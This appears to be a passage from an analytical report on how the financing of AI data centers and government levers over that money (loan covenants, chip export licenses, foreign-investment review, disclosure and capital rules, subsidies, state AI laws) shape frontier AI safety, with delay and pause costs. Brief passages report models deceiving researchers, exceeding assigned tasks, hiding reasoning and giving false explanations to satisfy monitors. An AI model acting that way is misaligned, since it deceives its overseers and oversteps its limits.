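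The auditors could also be too lenient. If the developer paid them and could choose others next time, they would have the same conflict of interest as the agencies that gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities before 2008. Lenders could choose and pay the auditor instead, but they also want the project to continue. Limited access to information is another problem, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show. Laws that require audits could make the covenant cheaper because lenders could use the required report.

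Developers might borrow from another lender to avoid a covenant. A covenant would have the most effect if many lenders adopted the same terms, but competition authorities might object if the lenders coordinated. It could also make matters worse if it slowed a developer that accepted outside scrutiny while a less careful rival paid for its data centers with its own cash.

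## What governments can attach to AI money

A developer that dislikes a lender's covenant can look for another lender, but governments are harder to avoid. The US government decides who may buy advanced chips and which foreigners may invest in American companies. Regulators decide what listed companies must disclose and how much capital banks must hold against loans. Governments also supply some of the land, power and money that data centers need. So far they have used these powers mainly to protect national security and the financial system, and rarely to make AI models safer.

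### Chip licenses for the Gulf

The US Commerce Department can license chip exports in stages, much as a lender pays out a loan in installments. It can hold back chips until the buyer meets the department's conditions, and it can judge each new request by how the buyer handled the last shipment. A Gulf developer that cannot get a license may be left with a data center that has no chips.

The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the UAE promised strict measures to prevent the chips from being diverted, and both countries would tighten checks on customers. Only American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers would have access to the computers. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reports that the plan grew to as many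 as 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. Some American officials thought the security terms lacked detail.

The United States approved the first licenses to export Nvidia chips to the UAE in October 2025, after the UAE met a financial condition. The National's *US approves first Nvidia chips to UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025) cites a US official who said the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States. The US government was therefore using its control of chip exports to bring in more money for American projects.

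In November 2025, the Commerce Department let G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The department did not publish the requirements, and *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) urged it to do so. Soliman estimates that one gigawatt takes about 500,000 chips, so G42's 35,000 would fill 1.4% of the 5-gigawatt campus. The UAE's ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch had arrived, and nothing more had reached G42 by early July, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

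The United States then dropped most of the license requirements. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets the UAE government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. The eight include OpenAI and xAI but not Anthropic, which could apply. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 unless the department renews it, and they are supposed to become American companies by then. The deadline gives the US government some power over G42, but Just Security found no new security promises in return for the looser rules.

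Just Security also warned that Chinese companies could now rent computing in the UAE more easily, because the limits on remote access had been part of the licenses. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closed much of that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries.

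The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Those already above the threshold need a license by mid-February 2027, or they risk losing access to future exports. G42 has to comply too, because the July rule kept restrictions on how buyers use chips.

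This gives lenders a reason to check who rents the computers. A data center that breaks the rule might be unable to replace its chips, which would reduce the income that repays the loan. The government can therefore influence loan contracts without regulating the lenders.

None of the published terms concern the safety of the models that customers train on these chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) calls the hardware "super intelligence" chips, but the rule only restricts who uses them and doesn't limit what those users build. The rule also formally removed an unenforced export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

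Governments could attach more detailed conditions. A January 2026 rule on chips sold to China limits shipments of a product to half the volume sold for use in the United States and requires buyers to screen remote users (Federal Register, 2026). A license for a Gulf campus could similarly require any frontier developer renting it to pass a safety audit. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes bills that would tighten chip controls for security reasons, which some members of Congress wanted to add to the annual defense act.

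### Reviews of foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury Department chairs, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block one. The first review lasts up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) note that investigations have become routine, and so has withdrawing and refiling a case to get more time.

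CFIUS looks at an investor's rights as well as the size of its stake when deciding whether the investor controls a company. In one example in the regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a foreign investor that buys 9% of a company has control because it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. In another, an investor buys 13% and appoints one of seven directors but doesn't have control, because its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders.

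CFIUS can also review a stake that gives no control if the company makes critical technology, runs critical infrastructure or holds sensitive personal data. The investor must get one of three things:

- a board seat, or the right to observe board meetings or nominate a director
- important technical information that is not public
- a say, beyond voting its shares, in decisions such as how the company develops or releases critical technology

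A frontier developer may fall into this group, though one argument that the developer makes critical technology no longer applies because the export control on model weights has ended.

These rules encourage foreign funds to buy shares without asking for any influence. A fund that only wanted a return could avoid a review, which it might trigger by asking to approve a model's release or read confidential safety tests. CFIUS protects developers from foreign governments that might steal or misuse their technology, but it also discourages some of the developers' largest investors from supervising safety.

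The committee can force an investor out after a deal. In 2023, Saudi Aramco's venture capital firm had to give up its stake in an AI chip startup backed by Altman, according to Semafor's *Gulf funds may be getting their wish for fast-track US deals*. Conditions can also give the government lasting power over a company. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) describes the "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the government veto certain decisions.

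The government could in theory ask for a similar veto over the release of dangerous models when a foreign fund invests in a developer. To justify the veto, it would have to show that the foreign investment created a national security risk, which would be hard if the model would be just as dangerous with American owners. No public CFIUS condition on a frontier developer concerns AI safety, though most of the committee's agreements are confidential.

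Current US policy is to speed up reviews of foreign investment. The Treasury is preparing a Known Investor Program, which would let frequent investors provide information in advance. It expects to introduce the program in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). Sovereign funds could qualify, and Pillsbury explains that investors would have to avoid partnerships with America's adversaries. The government could also ask investors to commit to supporting independent safety audits, but so far it has asked only for security commitments.

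### What securities law makes companies disclose

American securities law requires listed companies to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Courts weigh both how likely an uncertain event is and how much it would affect the company. A safety failure that could drive away a developer's biggest customers is probably material, but harm to the public may not be if it costs the company nothing.

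A company that sells shares to the public is liable for material errors in its registration statement. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly, so a bank has reason to question a developer's safety claims before a listing. After the listing, the company must report material cyberattacks within four business days of deciding they are material. No similar rule covers a model that deceives its testers or helps someone make a weapon.

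A company can also be sued for describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Alphabet discovered in 2018 that a software flaw had exposed data from its social network Google+, but told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that warned its models "might" escape control when one already had.

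These rules do little to inform people about OpenAI, which is not listed. Laws against fraud apply when it sells shares privately, but it doesn't have to publish regular reports. Its listed backers must disclose its problems only if they are material to the backers themselves. Microsoft owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, so an accident that cost OpenAI $1 billion would cost Microsoft's shareholders about $250 million, or 0.14% of the cash Microsoft's operations generated last year. The same accident would matter more to SoftBank.

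Many data center lenders get even less public information. Special-purpose vehicles usually sell their bonds privately to large institutions under an exemption from registration. The buyers can negotiate for more information, but they mostly want to know about the lease and the guarantor.

Disclosing a danger doesn't oblige a developer to reduce it, but once the warning is public, customers, insurers and lawmakers can use it.

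### How bank and insurance rules change the price of a loan

Bank supervisors can make a type of loan more expensive by requiring banks to hold more capital against it. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Under the international Basel standard, a bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight and holds capital equal to at least 8% of the result. The standard weight for unrated project finance is 130% before the project operates and 100% afterward.

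A bank that lends $1 billion to a finished data center needs $80 million of capital for the loan. If a supervisor raised the risk weight to 150%, the bank would need $120 million. If shareholders' money costs the bank ten percentage points more than borrowed money, the extra $40 million would cost $4 million a year, and the bank would have to charge 0.4 points more on the loan to cover it. That is small compared with the 3.25-point gap between CoreWeave's cheapest and most expensive loans in the earlier table.

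Limits on how much a bank can lend matter more. Under the Basel standard, a large bank cannot lend more than a quarter of its core capital to one company or connected group. When a bank uses a guarantee to reduce its capital requirement, the loan also counts toward the limit on its lending to the guarantor. If a supervisor treated several borrowers as one group because they all depended on OpenAI, the limit could stop a bank that had already lent to some of them from lending to another.

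Insurance regulators base capital requirements largely on credit ratings. Before adjustments, a US life insurer must hold capital equal to about 0.7% of the value of a bond rated A+, such as Hyperion's, 1.5% for one rated BBB, such as the Michigan campus's, and 4.5% for one rated BB. Regulators could make a bond much less attractive to insurers by rejecting a generous rating.

All these rules concern financial losses. Supervisors who have warned about AI debt are worried about falling prices and concentrated lending, not dangerous models. But supervisors could consider some safety risks without a new law. They could ask banks what would happen if a court or government stopped a developer from selling its main model for six months. A bank that could not answer might have to hold more capital, and would then have reason to ask the developer about its safety tests.

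Such a rule would do little about catastrophic risk, because a bank's loss, like an insurer's, is capped. It could also push borrowers toward private credit funds, which don't face bank capital rules.

### OpenAI and the government backstop

Public support could give a government more power than regulation, because a company that wants the money has to accept the terms. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped for help from banks, private equity and perhaps government. She spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee, that allows the financing to happen." She said the guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let OpenAI finance more of its chips with debt.

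A government guarantee can let a developer borrow more at a lower rate. Suppose a site costs 100 and lenders will advance 60 at 9% interest. If the government guarantees the debt, they might advance 80 at 5%. Yearly interest falls from 5.4 to 4, and the owners put in 20 instead of 40, so the same equity pays for twice as many sites. If the site turns out to be worth only 30, taxpayers lose 50. The guarantee would also remove the restraint that skeptical lenders put on optimistic borrowers.

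Friar's remarks caused a backlash, and that evening she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that her use of the word had "muddied the point". The next day, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He said that if one of the country's major developers failed, others would take its place. He added that the government did want to make permits and power easier to get.

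In a longer statement the same day, Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters," and added that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories. He also suggested that governments could build and own data centers for their own benefit.

Reporters then drew attention to a letter OpenAI had sent the White House on October 27. In it, OpenAI asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and electrical equipment. If the credit applied to the whole cost of a $44 billion, one-gigawatt site, it would be worth about $15 billion. OpenAI also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of grid equipment.

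Altman's statement and the letter can both be accurate, because a guarantee makes taxpayers pay when a project fails, while a tax credit costs them money even if it succeeds. But the letter shows that OpenAI wanted large public support in other forms. The public argument was about who should bear the losses, and neither OpenAI nor the White House proposed making support depend on safety.

### Public loans, land and tax breaks

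The US government already helps finance power. The Department of Energy's *Energy Dominance Financing Amendments* (2025) updated the department's rules for loan guarantees. In November 2025 the department lent Constellation, a power company, $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will supply Microsoft. It justified the loan by citing the need for reliable and affordable power.

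A plan to lease federal land came closest to including a real safety condition. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to lease sites for AI data centers and to require developers to evaluate the national security implications of models they built there. President Trump revoked the order that July. His own order offered federal land and financial support for large data centers without that requirement.

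Tax breaks are worth more than most public loans and usually come with fewer conditions. Federal law lets a company deduct the full cost of new computers in the first year. Compared with the usual five-year schedule, that postpones about $5 billion of tax on $30 billion of computers. Many states also exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Virginia has generally required at least $150 million of investment and 50 new jobs for its exemption. At a 6% tax rate, such an exemption would save a company $1.8 billion on $30 billion of computers, and more each time it replaced them. If a state also required a safety audit, the exemption would still be worth far more than the audit could cost.

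### Using state AI laws in loan contracts

Laws in three states will give lenders some of the measurable evidence that a safety condition needs.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and sets the usual reporting deadline at 72 hours. Its oversight office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

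Unlike most of the conditions above, these laws are directly about AI safety, but their penalties are small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue, while a lender could withhold $5 billion for the same failure.

The safety covenant described earlier could use the laws in three ways. It could require the developer to follow its published framework, so that violating the framework would also breach the contract. It could rely on the Illinois audit instead of requiring a separate one. It could also require the developer to give the lender a confidential copy of each incident report. Without that clause, the lender might never see the reports, because California keeps them out of public records and publishes only anonymized summaries.

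The contract should penalize late or missing reports, not the incidents themselves. If every reported incident raised the interest rate, a developer would have a reason not to report borderline cases. Lenders would also have to read the audits carefully, because an audit may cover only whether a company followed its framework, not whether the framework was any good.

The main duties in California's law apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach. A lender could require the same reports for every frontier model, however much computation its training used.

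### Whether companies could avoid the conditions

Builders could take their projects to countries with fewer rules. Chip controls are the hardest to escape this way because they apply to American chips abroad, even if the owner moves the chips or changes their use. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would also ban some American investments in sensitive technology in countries such as China and require investors to report others. But these rules don't stop an American fund from financing a data center in France or the UAE.

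Laws that apply to AI developers are harder to avoid by moving a data center than laws that apply to the data center itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California and must follow its laws whether they train a model in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

Companies could also use their own cash, which bank rules and loan conditions do not cover. Strict loan conditions would therefore affect neoclouds most and Google least, even though Google trains frontier models and most neoclouds do not. State AI laws and export controls apply regardless of how a company funds its data centers, so a government worried about the most capable models would do better to regulate developers directly and use financial conditions to strengthen enforcement.

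The biggest obstacle to attaching conditions may be that governments want the data centers. The United States sold chips to the UAE partly in return for investment, and Just Security suggests that the Trump family's business ties to G42's royal owner may also have helped the UAE. In December 2025, Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court. He also put a condition on public money to discourage regulation, telling officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws they considered too burdensome.

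Some states and towns restricted data centers during 2026, but a government that pays for part of a project becomes reluctant to stop it, as a lender would. If a safety audit gave officials a reason to delay SoftBank's Ohio campus, for example, doing so would leave some of the power plants built under the agreement with Japan without their main customer.

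## How debts and expected returns push against caution

Everyone with money in a data center, including any government that helped pay for it, has a reason to keep it on schedule, because they lose something when it stands idle. An AI developer that holds back a model may also lose revenue while its bills stay the same.

### What six idle months cost

Suppose a company builds a $50 billion site, borrows 70% of the money at 8% interest and installs $30 billion of chips that last five years. If the site sits idle for six months, the company owes $1.4 billion in interest on its $35 billion of debt, and the chips lose a tenth of their useful life, worth $3 billion. The six idle months cost $4.4 billion, or about $24 million a day.

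The second column below replaces the round numbers with Epoch AI's cost estimate for one gigawatt, the share of debt that the BlackRock-led partnership is aiming for, and the interest rate on the Hyperion bonds.

| | Round numbers | Sourced figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the site | $50 billion | $44 billion |
| Debt | $35 billion at 8% | $30.8 billion at 6.58% |
| Computing equipment | $30 billion over five years | $30 billion over five years |
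| Interest for six months | $1.4 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Lost chip life | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Total | $4.4 billion | $4.0 billion |

The cost of the delay depends more on how long the chips last than on the interest rate. With the sourced figures, the delay costs $6.0 billion if the chips last three years and $3.2 billion if they last seven. Borrowing at the 9.675% that CoreWeave paid on its June bonds would add only about $0.5 billion.

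Most of the cost of a delay would therefore exist even if the owner had paid in cash. But the owner has already spent the money lost on the chips, while interest must be paid during the delay, so debt mainly increases the risk that the owner runs out of cash and adds less to the total cost.

These figures are also close to the worst case, because a developer that holds back one model can usually still use the site's computers to serve customers with its existing models or to run safety experiments. If that work recovered 80% of the $4.4 billion, the delay would cost about $0.9 billion.

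### Who pays when a developer waits

Under a take-or-pay lease, the tenant pays for computers even when they are idle. If a frontier developer with such a lease delays a release out of caution, its shareholders bear the cost, while the site's owner and lenders still get their money. The owner and lenders therefore have no reason to press for a release unless they think the developer might run out of cash. If the developer could instead pay only for the computing it used, the owner would bear the cost of the delay.

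*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing and must pay for much of it regardless of how much it uses. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can leave with little or no notice. In June, customers' remaining commitments to Anthropic were about $10.8 billion, or 2% of what it had promised its suppliers. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these obligations. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign longer contracts with minimum payments.

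Fixed costs turn a small loss of revenue into a large loss of profit. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin as 11% in the third quarter, which implies a profit of about $1.8 billion on revenue of $16.8 billion. In the earlier example, a delay that lowered revenue by 5% for six weeks cost $390 million. If Anthropic's costs stayed the same, that would cut the quarter's profit by about a fifth. Anthropic could easily afford this after its record share sale, but a developer with little cash might have to raise money just as its growth slowed.

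Shareholders' expectations can put more pressure on a company than debt does. At Anthropic's stock market debut, investors valued it at about 40 times its sales over the previous year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Almost all of that value depends on future growth. If a delay pushed back all of a company's future profits by six months, an investor who requires a 10% annual return would value the company 4.7% lower. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is a loss of $47 billion, more than ten times the cost of the idle site.

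Shareholders also have a reason to want caution. In September, the investment research firm 22V Research (2026) reported that investors worried about an AI model causing a large cyberattack and the government responding by regulating or stopping development. Suppose such an event would halve the value of a $1 trillion company. A six-week delay that cost $390 million would be worth it to shareholders if it lowered the chance of that event by 0.08 percentage points. If the delay instead pushed back all future profits by six weeks, it would cost about $11 billion and would have to lower the chance by 2.2 points. Investors' attitude to a delay therefore depends largely on whether they expect rivals to take the lead in the meantime.

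### What happened when developers held back

OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, even though the company depends on outside money. It had planned to release the model in October, but the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

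Financial pressure evidently did not prevent the cancellation. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. The cancellation may have contributed to its weak revenue growth in October and November, although competition could also explain it.

OpenAI is not listed, so no share price shows how its investors reacted. SoftBank made its last payment the following month, but it had already promised the money. SoftBank's shares fell when Altman ruled out a 2026 listing because of safety concerns, but its shareholders may have cared less about the safety problems than about the delay before SoftBank could sell its OpenAI stake.

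In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described similar worries about stronger models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could release these models safely. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees who understood the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us," and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

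Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. This would not remove the financial pressure, because a developer would still have computers to pay for and could use an unreleased model to do research or build products. Anthropic warned that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic's shares fell sharply on the day Axios published these concerns, but there were other reasons for the fall. By mid-morning they were down 9%, while Nvidia was down 7% and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius were down 8%. In *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, Moadel (2026) cites worries about interest rates, sanctions on Iran and competition from models that anyone can download. The fall in Anthropic's shares later reached 12%, according to Yicai's *Anthropic股价大跌12%* (2026). The employees' warnings might explain some of the difference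 between Anthropic and the other companies, but not much of the initial drop.

Six days later, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

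For a company worth about $1 trillion, a 7% rise is about $70 billion, far more than the likely cost of a six-week delay. Investors may have been reassured that Anthropic was reducing its risks. But the shares may also have been recovering from the previous week's fall, or responding to rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to break encryption. The rise is better evidence that investors will tolerate a short delay than that they want one.

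Reports also differ on how much Anthropic was giving up. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Such a pause could reduce revenue within weeks, whereas a delay in training mostly affects later products and frees computers for other work.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Claude was its first product, so Anthropic had no sales growth to protect and far smaller commitments than it has now. The shorter delay of six weeks in 2026 is consistent with growing financial pressure, but AI was also progressing much faster by then, so a delay of that length could make more difference.

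Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this sets it back in the short term, but argues that sometimes it doesn't.

### What investors spent on the 2026 elections

Investors who think safety rules will lower their returns can also try to block them. In the 2026 US elections, they did this mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

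| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic supports a related nonprofit |
| Spending on the Bores primary in New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

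Andreessen and Horowitz founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so the largest known donations from investors went to the side that wanted fewer rules. Public First's best-known backers are a developer and its chief executive. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to the nonprofit but barred it from using the money on elections. Anthropic might gain from strict rules it already follows if complying costs its rivals more.

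A large donation can make sense for an investor even if it is unlikely to change the outcome. Suppose an investor owns $5 billion of AI shares and thinks a new law would reduce their value by 5%, or $250 million. Donating $25 million would pay off if it lowered the law's chance of passing by more than 10 percentage points. Members of the public whom the law would make safer might value it more in total, but each of them has much less reason to donate.

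The super PACs also hoped to discourage lawmakers from proposing rules. In July, Stan wrote in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) that the PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them. Their main target was Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. He lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

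After that race, Leading the Future became more careful. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." The same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and most Republicans whom either network had supported in close races lost.

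These results suggest that money could not overcome public opposition, though it may still have had some influence. Lawmakers may still avoid a fight with Leading the Future, which had just over $20 million left. The group also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which may sometimes keep voters from knowing who is paying. A watchdog says this arrangement broke disclosure rules. Even so, Altman had concluded by October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

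### Whether a crash would make AI safer

A crash would reduce the money available for building more powerful AI, but also the money available for making it safe.

The best argument for a crash is that it would give developers more time to make AI safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risks if developers used it for safety research. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from the weaker models of that time. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly.

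Amodei wants a deliberate slowdown rather than a crash, but he says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. A crash would slow many companies at once without an agreement, and it would give lawmakers more time. Illinois, for example, will not require audits of frontier developers until 2028, and some forecasters expect AI to outperform top experts at almost everything before then.

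However, a crash would probably delay AI progress by less than Amodei wants. The earlier calculations suggest that halving chip spending might delay it by three to nine months. China's state-funded developers might also lose less money than American ones, which would worry people like Amodei who don't want authoritarian governments to build powerful AI first.

The case against a crash is that developers would cut safety work while facing more pressure to earn money. Suppose a developer spends 60 a year on computing contracts it cannot cancel, 10 on safety and 30 on everything else. If its funds fall from 100 to 80, it has to halve the 40 it can still control. If it cuts everything in that 40 equally, safety spending falls by 50%, from 10 to 5, although its funds fell by only 20%.

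Now suppose a dangerous level of capability was two years away, and the crash delays it by six months. Without the crash, the developer would have spent 20 on safety before reaching that level. With the crash, it spends only 12.5, even though it has more time. It would have spent 25 if it had protected its safety budget. In this example, the crash increases total safety spending only if the developer cuts its annual safety budget by less than 20%.

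Spending is an imperfect measure of safety research, because some of that research needs time more than money, and researchers at universities and nonprofits could continue during the delay. But a developer short of cash would have more reason to release a model that its staff had doubts about. Anthropic was able to move more than 100 people to safety and security soon after raising a record sum from investors. A company struggling to pay for its computers might move people out of that work.

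A crash would also leave fewer companies at the frontier, since smaller developers and neoclouds have the most trouble raising money. Having only a few large companies might make it easier for governments to supervise them and for the companies to agree on a slower pace. But the remaining companies would have more political influence and could buy computers cheaply from failed rivals. When investors returned, progress could speed up again with fewer competitors and possibly smaller safety teams.

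The harmful effects seem most likely at a developer with large fixed payments, little cash and a powerful model close to release. OpenAI fits that description better than Google, which has other sources of income, or Anthropic, which has just raised enough money to wait. A crash that mainly hurt neoclouds would be less dangerous, but would also do less to slow the leading developers.

### What an agreed pause would require of existing contracts

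Developers could still earn money during a pause in developing more capable AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but preserve access to current, safe uses of AI. Revenue from those uses could pay some of the developers' bills.

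But much of their computing goes to research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to research and develop future models and $2.4 billion to serve customers, according to Kahn. If a pause stopped most of that research, up to 80% of this computing would need another use. Safety research and new customers could take some of it, but Anthropic signed its contracts expecting rapid growth.

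Some contracts are easy to leave. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, and either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic would owe about $3.75 billion for the notice period, compared with the roughly $36 billion due from January 2027 to May 2029. If Anthropic left during a pause, SpaceX would have to find another customer.

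Other obligations last longer or involve more companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a 20-year lease with TeraWulf for a Kentucky campus that will open in stages in 2027 and 2028. It also describes a company that bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and owes about $35 billion. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would have to cover much of the loss, and the lenders could lose some of the rest. An agreed pause would therefore need the consent of lenders and guarantors, or a law that overrode their contracts.

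A developer that paused voluntarily would probably have no legal excuse for withholding rent, because the decision was its own. A government order might provide an excuse, depending on the wording of each contract. But excusing the developer would only move the loss to the data center's owner and the owner's lenders, and lenders might then charge more interest on loans for future data centers.

Future contracts could specify who pays during a pause. For example, the tenant could owe only enough rent to cover the interest, and the lease and the loan could both run longer to make up for the missed payments. For the $50 billion site, the tenant would pay $1.4 billion over six months. Nobody could recover the other $3 billion, because the chips would still be six months closer to obsolescence. The developer, the owner and perhaps a government would have to agree on how to divide that loss.

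The contracts would also have to define what counts as a pause, such as an order under a named law. Otherwise, a tenant with too few customers could claim to be pausing for safety.

Short delays that everyone expects would be easier to finance. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, Nolan reports. Even if the $50 billion site were completely idle, 14 days would cost about $340 million and 90 days about $2.2 billion. If the law required the waiting period, lenders could include it in repayment schedules, and no developer would lose ground to domestic rivals by observing it.
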